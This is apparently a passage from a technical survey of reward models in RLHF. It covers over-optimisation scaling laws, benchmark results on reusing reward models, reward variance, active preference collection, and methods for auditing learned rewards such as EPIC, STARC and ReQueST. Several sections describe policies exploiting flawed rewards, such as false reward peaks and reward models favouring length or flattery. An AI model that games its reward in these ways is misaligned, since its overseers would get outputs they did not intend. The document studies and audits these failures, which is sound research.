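where π_ref is the language model before this training. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average, over the answers π gives, of the logarithm of how many times more likely π is than π_ref to give that answer. The weight λ determines how heavily the objective penalises this movement.

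When a reward model is reused to train another language model, only the prompts and answers change, because the dynamics always consist of adding each new word to the text. The new model writes answers unlike those the annotators compared, and every training step moves its answers further from those comparisons. The reward model's accuracy on the original comparisons is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on the answers it will later score.

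### Optimising a fixed reward model too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens as training moves the answers. A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for the annotators, so they could measure the true score at every stage. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises their result, the gold score first rises with the square root of the KL divergence and then declines. This decline is called over-optimisation. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, their formula for the gain in gold score is

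R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and of its dataset. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gain is back at zero when d is e times as large, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The reward model's own score gives no warning of this, because training keeps pushing it up.

Later work found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula to results from such methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence but about the same as that of a quadratic in d, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

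It is still unclear how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the dataset but did not find an explicit law for its effect, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out. Someone deciding how many comparisons to collect would need such a law.

In iterated RLHF, developers repeatedly collect new feedback, retrain the reward model and optimise the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation tends to decrease from round to round, with diminishing gains. Restarting each round from the original policy was robust, whereas policies that started elsewhere often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. A policy can therefore retain what it learned from the old reward model even after new feedback has corrected that model.

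### One benchmark, two uses

A reward model's *accuracy* is the share of comparisons in which it gives the better answer the higher score. People usually look at accuracy when choosing a published reward model, but it can mislead them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among top reward models, those with higher scores on the benchmark RewardBench tended to give worse results after RLHF.

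Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased user questions. On most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing earns 25%. They then tested whether scores on the benchmark predict how well a reward model works in two uses.

The first was best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to pick from 16 answers by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an 8-billion-parameter language model that had not yet had any preference training. Across the reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result on seven tests, including mathematics and coding.

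They also used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, that model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table covers 14 of the reward models, grouped by the language model they started from and the preference dataset they learned from (Tulu or Skywork). The last two columns use different sets of tests, so their levels aren't comparable.

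| Reward model started from | Preference data | Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, or both | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu, or both | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first row, reward model accuracy made almost no difference to PPO. The policy scored 60.2 with the reward model that had the lowest benchmark score and 59.8 with the one that had the highest. Accuracy did matter when it was very low. The three reward models left out of the table did badly on the benchmark, and the worst of them, which scored 6.1, lowered the policy's score to 38.0.

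The Llama-based reward models were the best at selecting answers but improved the policy least. The preference data doesn't explain the difference. Among reward models trained on both datasets with the same learning rate and one pass through the data, a Tulu-based one raised the policy's average by 6.3 points, while two Llama-based ones raised it by 0.4 and 1.7. This gap appeared even though both starting models, Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, descend from the same pretrained model. Malik and colleagues tested only reward models that split text into the same units as the policy, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with less closely related models.

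They did not establish the cause of the gap. In a separate test with 977 prompts, they found that reward models rank answers from their own parent model or its close relatives slightly higher than other reward models do. This tendency could distort the scores of a policy from another family, but nobody has shown that it accounts for a gap of this size.

They advise reusing the recipe for a good reward model instead of the finished model. This means keeping the comparisons and using them to train a new reward model, starting from a model from the same family as the new policy. However, the comparisons may also favour some policies. The Tulu data include answers written by Tulu 3 8B SFT, and the experiment trained no policy from another family.

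### New prompts and new languages

The middle row of the table shows transfer to new prompts. Its two reward models were trained only on Skywork, while the PPO prompts came from the Tulu data. They improved the policy by 2.9 and 4.4 points, about 60% of the average gain in the first row. Unlike the r/askvet experiment, this one trained a policy on the transferred reward. But Skywork has only 80,000 comparisons to Tulu's 270,000, and the two datasets differ in their answers as well as their prompts, so the smaller gain isn't due to the prompts alone. Reward models trained on both datasets did as well as those trained only on Tulu, so broadening the data did not make them worse for this policy.

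There is less evidence on reusing reward models across languages. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) cites earlier findings that a reward model trained only on English comparisons can also score answers in other languages. It also describes the more cautious option of translating each answer into English before scoring it.

### The right order with nearly equal scores

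Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that, because of this dependence, training on an accurate reward model can be extremely slow. The speed depends on the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the current policy's answers to a prompt.

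Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and two reward models X and Y score them as follows.

| Answer | True reward | Score from X | Score from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vague | 0 | 0.98 | −1 |
| False | −1 | −1 | 0.98 |

Reward model X ranks all three pairs of answers correctly, while reward model Y wrongly ranks the false answer above the vague one. If a policy gives the clear and vague answers half the time each and almost never gives the false one, its reward variance is 0.0001 under X and 1 under Y.

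In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable weight. Without a KL penalty, a small training step changes an answer's weight in proportion to

π(y|x) × (r(x, y) − the policy's average score).

Under X the average score is 0.99, so the push towards the clear answer is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Under Y the average is 0 and the push is 0.5. The push under Y is always 100 times the push under X, whatever the probabilities, so training on X takes 100 times as long to make the clear answer, say, 90% likely. Y is the less accurate reward model but much better for this policy, because its mistake is about an answer the policy doesn't give.

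A KL penalty also limits how far the policy can move from the original model. The best policy under the penalised objective multiplies the original odds between two answers by exp(gap in scores/λ). With λ = 0.05, X multiplies the odds of the clear answer by about 1.5, so its probability rises from 50% to only 60%, however long training lasts. Under Y it rises to almost 100%.

Suppose a different policy gives the clear answer half the time and the false answer the other half. The variances then swap, and training is 100 times slower on Y than on X. Both reward models cover the same range of scores, but neither is better in general, because each gives clearly different scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to the other's.

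Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance, averaged over the training prompts, to the power −⅓. Their proof covers language models in general but assumes exact gradients and very small steps. For simpler policies like those in the example, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one, and that the best reward model can depend on the starting policy. In best-of-n selection, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because only the order of the rewards matters. In PPO, the gaps between rewards matter too. This could help to explain why Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models did well at selection and badly in PPO, but they did not report the models' reward variance.

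### Comparisons of a policy's own answers

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They varied the share of prompts whose comparisons used the policy's own answers rather than answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A high-quality published reward model provided the preferences and served as the ground truth, and the researchers put all scores on a common scale.

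| Share of prompts with the policy's own answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |

They also compressed the gaps in the ground truth while keeping its order, which gave a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of only 0.111. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the learned reward models did better than the ground truth, whose variance was 0.256. With longer training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner with a learned reward model than with the ground truth, and sometimes fell.

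After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and overall accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which was built to be accurate and slow. Razin and colleagues caution that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with the gain.

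For reuse, the last column of the table matters most. Collecting every comparison from the policy's own answers, a form of policy-focused querying, produced the highest variance and the best accuracy on those answers. But the resulting reward model was 13 percentage points less accurate on UltraFeedback answers than the one trained only on them. Using UltraFeedback answers for a quarter of the prompts recovered 10 of those points and lowered accuracy on the policy's own answers by less than half a point. If another language model's answers resemble those in UltraFeedback, this mixture would be a precaution with little downside. It would also add some of the variety that was missing in the relearning failures.

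Razin and colleagues did not use these five reward models to train a second, different policy. In another experiment, they trained several small language models on four published reward models, and the best reward model varied with the starting policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score of the four had the highest variance for every policy. High variance speeds up training toward whatever outputs a reward model scores highly, so the reward it assigned increased the most, but the true reward did not rise with it because the model was inaccurate.

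### Choosing which answers to compare

Active preference collection means choosing which answers to have annotators compare. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested nine ways of choosing in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For every prompt, 30 language models wrote answers, one of the nine methods picked two of them, and a large language model judged which was better. The researchers used each resulting dataset to train a reward model and, separately, a policy with DPO, starting both from Tulu 3 8B SFT. The policy column gives the policy's average improvement on four tests, and the last column gives the reward model's improvement on RewardBench 2.

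| Rule | The two answers it picks | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | One from a small Qwen model, one from a large one | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| DRTS | The best under one sampled reward, the worst under another | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| MaxMin | The judge's best and worst of all 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
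| Random | Any two | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random answers, and one of the other three | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| DTS | The best under each of two sampled rewards | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| InfoMax | The pair whose comparison is most uncertain | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| MaxMinLCB | A cautious choice of the best answer, and its closest rival | +0.016 | +0.230 |

The two rankings agree only in part, with a rank correlation of about 0.18 between the last two columns across all nine rules. Much of the disagreement comes from DeltaQwen, which produced the best policy but by far the worst reward model. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety in the comparisons, which all involve the same two Qwen models. DeltaQwen's policies also did much worse under two other training methods than under DPO.

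InfoMax, the purest accuracy-focused rule in the table, produced a reward model at least as good as the one from random pairs, but a clearly worse policy. DTS and MaxMinLCB resemble policy-focused querying because they look for the best answer, yet they produced worse reward models and policies than random pairs did. They found strong answers but compared them with other strong answers. On the judge's five-point scale, the preferred answers under DTS averaged 4.86 and the rejected ones 4.58. Under DRTS the averages were 4.75 and 1.97, which gives a much clearer training signal. A rule that is good at finding the best answer may therefore collect poor data for training a policy to produce it.

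DRTS and DeltaUCB came near the top in both columns, which suggests that one dataset can serve both purposes. Their advantage for reward models is less certain, because when Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average improvements on RewardBench 2 were 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as for random pairs in the table. The policies still improved by 0.114 and 0.101 respectively, well above the result for random pairs.

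With the two new selection rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced better policies than 60,000 random ones, while reward models needed about 40,000 to match training on the full dataset without active selection. This fits the general pattern that learning a good policy takes fewer questions than learning an accurate reward.

Melikidze and colleagues report another failure of reuse. In early experiments, they labelled comparisons with the published reward model that had the highest benchmark score of those they tested. Policies trained on these comparisons were significantly worse, so the team chose a general language model as the judge instead.

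### When active choice is worth the effort

Most studies of active collection score only the trained policy. *ActiveDPO* (2025), for example, compares query rules by the average reward of the policy's answers. The results of these studies vary widely. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection of answer pairs with an active rule in DPO training on the policy's own latest answers. The active rule picked the prompts where the policy was least certain, then the pairs with the largest gap in estimated reward. It did not consistently increase how often a judge preferred the new policy to the old one, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random selection. Its clearest benefit was stability in one small model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability under random selection.

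This rule and the one used by Melikidze and colleagues both favour large gaps, so the different results may be due to the answers available to choose from. Oh and colleagues drew every pair from a single policy, whose answers to a prompt are likely to be similar in quality. The choice of pair can matter much more when the answers come from 30 models of very different strength.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports far larger savings in labels. Its method updates the reward model and the language model together as labels arrive, and uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched RLHF that used 200,000 labels collected in advance. The method combines several changes, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of how comparisons are chosen. The reward model also develops alongside one policy, as in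 the relearning experiments, where a good policy did not guarantee a reusable reward.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) aims for a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly, a goal between finding the best answer and learning every score. If one answer is known to lead another by between 2 and 6 points, the learner can skip that pair. If the lead is between −0.5 and 0.5, the learner should query the pair, even though that interval is much narrower, because either answer could be better. Zhao and Jun object to judging a reward model only by whether it finds the best answer, because it may still confuse the second with the third. That confusion would matter in reuse if the next language model rarely produced the best answer. Best-of-n selection needs only the correct order, but Razin and colleagues showed that correct order doesn't guarantee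 fast reinforcement learning.

Their advice to compare near-ties seems to contradict Melikidze and colleagues' preference for large gaps, but the two studies have different goals. A learner that must order every pair in a fixed collection eventually has to decide the close ones, whereas a policy in training may benefit more from clear examples of good and bad answers.

None of these studies tests whether collecting comparisons to improve one policy makes the reward model less useful for training others. A test would need two sets of comparisons of the same size, one chosen to improve a particular policy and the other to make the reward model accurate across many models' answers. Researchers would fit a reward model to each set, then use each one to train the original policy and then a language model from another family. Melikidze and colleagues come close, but they trained their policies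 directly on the comparisons, so their policy scores don't show how well the reward models work in training. They have released their datasets, so others could fit reward models to them and use those to train policies. A smaller test could use Razin and colleagues' five reward models to train a second policy. Both studies took their preferences from a language model or another reward model, so a further step would be to use human annotators.

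## Auditing a reward function in states the policy never visits

Auditors often ask about outcomes that the policy avoids. Before a self-driving car goes on sale, for example, a regulator may ask how its reward model ranks hitting a parked car, a dog and a pedestrian. An error in this ranking would go unnoticed until the car could not avoid a collision, for instance because its brakes had failed.

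*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a minimal example of the problem. An agent can reach states A, B and C, and the user likes A best and C least. The agent correctly learns that A is best but wrongly learns that C is better than B. It goes to A while it can, so no amount of watching it in the original environment would reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C instead of B.

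Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, argue that a reward may be easier to understand than a policy. They borrow an example in which a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive at the airport even though you can't predict any of the turns. They expect the difference between understanding rewards and understanding policies to grow as agents become more capable. However, their argument is about objectives, and a neural network that has learned an objective can be much harder to understand than the objective itself.

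### A reward that looks for the wrong thing

Michaud and colleagues tested this on rewards that should have been easy to learn. They gave the network the true reward for every step of an expert's trajectories. In their gridworld, a goal block appears in one of two corners, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for moving onto it and 0 otherwise. The network takes images of the board before and after each move as input.

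Michaud and colleagues first computed saliency maps, which show how much the network's output changes when each pixel changes slightly. The program that defines the true reward finds the goal in the "before" picture and checks whether the agent covers it in the "after" picture. The maps showed that the network relied almost entirely on the "after" picture. The researchers guessed that it had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if none is. The two rules always agree during training, because a goal block disappears only when the agent stands on it.

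They then checked the guess with pictures that they had altered by hand:

| Altered picture | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goal blocks, agent reaches one | 1 | About 0 |
| Many goal blocks, agent reaches one | 1 | Strongly negative |

In a new environment with a goal in both corners, the learned reward was about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so nearly every output was wrong. Yet policies trained on it did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. If the outputs were exactly 0 and −0.1, they would equal the true reward multiplied by 0.1 and lowered by 0.1, so going to a goal would still earn the most reward.

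Michaud and colleagues also imagine adding an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. An agent optimizing the learned reward would go straight to that object and earn nothing under the true reward. They did not run this experiment, so the failure is a prediction based on the rule they had found.

Their results on Atari games also show how hard it is to predict behaviour from a saliency map. In Seaquest, the learned reward depended most on the score display, and its output became much noisier when they removed the display. But without the display, a policy trained on the learned reward still earned 58% as much as one trained on the true reward (540 against 934). With the display, the figure was 41% (712 against 1,746).

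Saliency maps and altered inputs show what a reward depends on, but not whether that dependence affects the best policy. Swapping the two highest rewards when they are nearly equal can completely change what the agent does, even though multiplying every reward by 100 has no effect on its behaviour. Michaud and colleagues also warn that their methods can miss faults and create a false sense of security.

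### Low average error, high regret

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue in *STARC* that measuring a reward's average error on test data guarantees accuracy only on the distribution of that data, and that optimising a reward always changes the distribution.

Suppose the nursery in the household robot example is now open and makes up one in 1,000 of the test ratings. The learned reward is exact everywhere else but gives the nursery 1.1 instead of 0. Its average error is only 0.0011, but the robot chooses the nursery over the kitchen, which is worth 1, and loses the entire return of 9.

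Low average error does guarantee low regret if it is small enough compared with the probability of the rarest state. Let ε be the average error, and suppose that every state has a probability of at least p in the test data. No single error can then exceed ε/p, so the bound for uniformly accurate rewards gives

regret ≤ 2ε/(p(1 − γ)).

With p = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, an average error of 0.0011 allows a regret of 22. The robot can earn only 9, so this guarantees nothing. To limit regret to 0.9, a tenth of what the robot can earn, the average error must be below 0.000045. This limit gets stricter as the number of states grows, because the rarest state becomes rarer.

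For language models, the condition is almost impossible to meet. Suppose a model gives a nonsensical answer once in a million times. The true reward is 0 for that answer and 1 for all others. The reward model scores the nonsensical answer 2 and all others correctly, so its average error over the model's answers is two millionths. Under RLHF's penalised objective with λ = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the nonsensical answer by e²⁰, or about 485 million, and gives it 99.8% of the time. The penalty helps only if it is strong enough relative to the error.

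### A distance that ignores harmless differences

Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, which Ellis and colleagues used as one of their measures of agreement. It first removes potential shaping. For a move from s to s′ by action a, the standardised reward is

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently at random. To see why this works, add shaping with potential Φ to R, and let m be the average potential. The four terms change by

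- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),
- γ²m − γΦ(s′),
- Φ(s) − γm,
- γm − γ²m,

which add up to 0. Two rewards that differ only by shaping therefore have the same standardised form.

The next step is to choose a *coverage distribution*, a distribution over the moves on which to compare the rewards, and compute the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2).

Correlation ignores shifts and positive rescaling, so the distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

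Suppose that, in the example with A, B and C, the true rewards for entering them are 2, 1 and 0, and the learned rewards are 2, 0 and 1. When a reward depends only on the state the agent enters, standardising it subtracts a constant, so the EPIC distance depends only on the correlation of the raw rewards. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut for tasks where the agent has to reach a goal. With equal coverage, the deviations from the mean are 1, 0 and −1 for the true reward and 1, −1 and 0 for the learned one. Their products add up to 1, and each set of squares adds up to 2, so ρ = 1/2 and the distance is √(0.5/2) = 0.5.

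Other coverage distributions give other answers:

| Coverage of A, B and C | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 50%, 50%, none | 1 | 0 |
| None, 50%, 50% | −1 | 1 |

Reducing the coverage of B and C to 1% each lowers the distance, but the error remains visible. Leaving out C hides it completely. The last two rows are both correct, because the two rewards agree about every choice the agent will face if it can never reach C, and disagree about the only choice left if A closes. So an auditor has to specify where the reward will be used, just as a learner does when choosing its questions.

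Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of using a learned reward is at most

16K × ‖R‖₂ × distance/(1 − γ).

Here ‖R‖₂ is the typical size of the true reward. K is the largest ratio, over all moves and time steps, of how often the optimal policy for either reward makes a move to how often that move appears in the coverage distribution. If one of these policies makes a move that the coverage distribution leaves out, no finite K exists and the bound gives no guarantee. The bound also holds for new dynamics if the coverage distribution includes the moves that the optimal policies make under those dynamics.

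The bound is also very loose. With three states, three actions, uniform coverage and γ = 0.9, K can be as high as 27. For a distance of 0.5, the bound on regret is then about 2,800, although no policy's regret can exceed 20. The distance would have to be below about 0.0004 to guarantee a regret of at most 2.

### A mirage in the maze

In practice, a moderately small distance can still be informative. Gleave and colleagues compared several rewards with the true one in Fu and colleagues' maze, then trained policies on each reward in that maze and in a version with a wall moved. For coverage, they used transitions from random movements, an expert, and a mixture of both.

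| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

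For comparison, policies trained on the true reward scored −5.2 and −6.6. The distance distinguished the good learned rewards from the bad ones among the four under all three coverage distributions, and it also predicted success in the maze with the moved wall. The state-only AIRL reward did badly here, although Fu and colleagues reported near-perfect transfer with the same method on this task. The policies trained alongside the AIRL rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, so evaluating them there would not have revealed the problem.

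Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward by hand to break the measure. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random movements rarely reach that spot and the expert has no reason to go there, so under either of those distributions Mirage seems more accurate than any of the learned rewards. However, a policy trained on it goes to the wrong place. A mixture of expert and random actions exposes the fault because the expert's actions take the agent around the wall and the random ones make it stray from the goal.

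The mixture found the false peak because an expert was available and the maze had only one way around the wall. An auditor can't count on a mixture to do the same in a larger environment.

### Which moves should count

EPIC's first step combines states at random, which produces physically impossible moves. Gleave and colleagues intended this, since those moves may become possible under new dynamics. But a learned reward can give arbitrary values to such moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room, which never occurs in the training data.

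The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), an alternative to EPIC, uses a model of the dynamics to predict which states can follow each state, and removes shaping using only transitions that are possible or nearly so. Both distances were tested in a simulated robot arm task on two learned rewards, one fitted to labels and one fitted to comparisons. The policy trained on the label-fitted reward scored 82.3, and the policy trained on the comparison-fitted reward scored 32.8. With coverage from random movements, EPIC ranked the rewards in the wrong order, giving the label-fitted reward a distance of 0.182 and the other 0.165, where lower is better. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.050 and 0.064, and gave similar results with learned dynamics models in most cases.

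DARD assumes the dynamics will stay similar, so it lacks the robustness to new dynamics that EPIC was built for. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when all the moves available from a state have nearly the same reward, because noise in the reward model then dominates the comparison.

Skalse and colleagues criticise both EPIC and DARD. EPIC's bound compares regret with the size of the reward's values, which can be very large even when all policies earn nearly the same return. EPIC can also give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically. DARD has no regret bound, and impossible transitions can still influence it slightly.

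Their own family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), also removes differences that average out under the dynamics. Suppose an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. A reward of 1 for one room and 0 for the other is then equivalent to 0.5 for either, as long as the odds stay the same. One way to standardise a reward is to replace it with

E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)],

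where S′ is the next state under the real dynamics and V(s) is the value of state s under some fixed policy, such as random movement. Shaping lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s), so it cancels. The method then rescales both rewards to the same size and measures how far apart they are.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, measured as a share of the difference in return between the best and worst policies. The worst case covers any move from one policy to another that the learned reward prefers, including policies that are far from optimal. This is useful for auditing because a wrong ranking of B and C counts even when every optimal policy goes to A.

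In 49,152 comparisons of rewards in random environments with 32 states, STARC's correlation with regret was 0.856, against 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. In a continuous robot-arm task, STARC put the rewards in the expected order but estimated a distance of about 0.9 between the true reward and a shaped copy, which should have been 0.

STARC ignores rooms that nobody can enter, so an error in the reward for a locked nursery adds nothing to the distance. An auditor who knows the dynamics of the next house can compute the distance with those instead. Otherwise, the auditor can use EPIC, which includes the nursery, but its result is no more reliable than the reward's values for moves that never occurred in training.

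All three measures compare the learned reward with a true reward, which is available mainly in benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest two substitutes. One is a reference reward learned from a large human dataset. If the reference is within 0.05 of the true reward and the learned reward is within 0.10 of the reference, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true reward. The other is to train several rewards with different methods or data and check which agree. Agreement is weak evidence when the rewards share a source, because they may also share its faults.

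### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

An auditor who can still reach the person doesn't need a true reward for every state. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, present a method called ReQueST that asks about imagined behaviour before anyone deploys the agent. It first learns a model of the environment from random exploration. It then uses this model to construct four kinds of trajectory:

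- ones on which several reward networks disagree;
- ones with the highest predicted reward, to catch false peaks;
- ones with the lowest predicted reward, to check what the networks treat as unsafe;
- ones unlike any that the user has labelled before.

The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the networks train on the labels. The second kind of trajectory is a direct search for mirages. All the trajectories let the user see what the reward model has learned, so collecting the data also audits the model. Reddy and colleagues chose these simple rules because the learner doesn't know the test environment, so it can't calculate which labels would help most there.

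The clearest example is a navigation task on a square. The agent starts next to the goal and far from a trap in training, but in the test it starts near the trap and has to get around it. Two competing methods could request feedback only on trajectories from the training environment, and they never learned about the trap. Their agents never succeeded in the test and entered the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

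Reddy and colleagues designed this task so that a method could succeed only by asking about places outside ordinary training. The contrast therefore shows that such questions can matter, but not how often they do. A simpler method that asked about random positions on the map also learned the task but needed more questions.

ReQueST also outperformed the other methods in two other tasks. In the first, it had to recognise the handwritten digits 0 to 4 after training in an environment that contained only 5 to 9, but its model of possible images had been trained on all ten digits, so it could generate the missing ones. The second was a car-racing game, where the start states didn't change and the improvement came mainly from more varied training data. All the users were simulated, each result comes from three runs, and the dynamics were the same in training and testing.

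The method has a setting for how realistic the imagined trajectories must be. In the navigation task, they had to be generated without regard to realism, because no realistic trajectory reached the trap. In car racing, fully realistic trajectories worked best. Real users may find unrealistic images hard to judge, but the experiments used simulated users and could not test this. Learning the model of the environment can require visits to unsafe states, though the same model can then be used for many tasks.

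### Recent audits of language reward models

Reward models for language models can't be checked against a true reward, and an overall accuracy score, such as one from RewardBench 2, doesn't show what kind of error a reward model makes. Recent audits therefore test for specific faults.

*DynaCF* (2026) measures how much a reward model depends on surface features. It leaves the rejected answer in a pair unchanged and rewrites the preferred one to neutralise its formatting, length or tone without changing its content. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points before the rewrite and trails by 0.5 after it, the margin has changed by 2.5 and the preference has flipped. Michaud and colleagues' altered pictures use the same idea. When no valid rewrite exists, the method assigns a sensitivity of 0, so an auditor should count those pairs separately instead of treating the score as evidence of robustness.

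*BiasReducer* (2026) avoids rewriting by searching 140,000 real human preferences and keeping 1,000 pairs in which the person preferred the shorter answer. The longer answer in each pair is at least 1.3 times as long and has at least as much formatting. A reward model that always favours the longer answer would score 0% on this test and one that always favours the shorter answer would score 100%, so the test can detect a bias towards long answers but not a bias towards short ones.

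*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) investigates the origin of such biases. All four reward models it examines were trained on the Skywork preference data, where several surface features were already more common in preferred answers. By comparing how strongly these features correlate with human and model preferences, the paper finds that the models often rely on them more than people do. Because these models share training data, agreement between them would be poor evidence that they are right.

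*RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a separate model to explain a reward model's scores, using feedback on altered answers. The explanations suggest possible biases, which guide the choice of data for correcting the reward model.

These methods start from a list of suspected faults or from altered versions of existing answers. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) instead covers every possible answer of one token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. The researchers scored all of the roughly 256,000 tokens for a Gemma model and 128,000 for Llama 3 as answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", then sorted them. When they gave the same prompt to language models trained with such rewards, the most probable tokens were mostly common words such as "The" and "A". The policy's tendency toward ordinary writing hid the preferences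 that were visible in the reward model's scores, though a different prompt might have given more comparable results.

Every possible answer can be scored only because the answers are so short. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about 16 billion two-token answers. A high score for a single word also doesn't determine how the model will score an essay that contains it.

### Reading the reward or training on it

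The alternative to these methods is to train a policy on the reward and see what it does, as McKinney and colleagues did with their relearners. Gleave and colleagues note that a bad result may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward, that a good result holds only for the test environment, and that training takes a lot of compute. By contrast, they could estimate EPIC distances in as little as 17 seconds in a simple simulated task.

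Training pushes a policy towards high reward, so unlike a fixed sample of states, it tends to uncover states that the reward overrates, including ones the auditor never thought of. It found the mirage that both random movements and the expert had missed. Training is much less useful for finding states that the reward underrates, because the policy learns to avoid them. The pear that the food robot undervalued would never have appeared in its behaviour, and the regulator's question about dogs and pedestrians has the same difficulty. Someone has to evaluate the reward directly in those states.

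Distances also ignore some differences that affect training. EPIC, DARD and STARC all remove shaping, which affected how fast Sapora and colleagues' policies learned. They also ignore scale, which matters under a KL penalty. Two rewards at a distance of 0 therefore have the same best policy, but an algorithm may find it faster with one than with the other.

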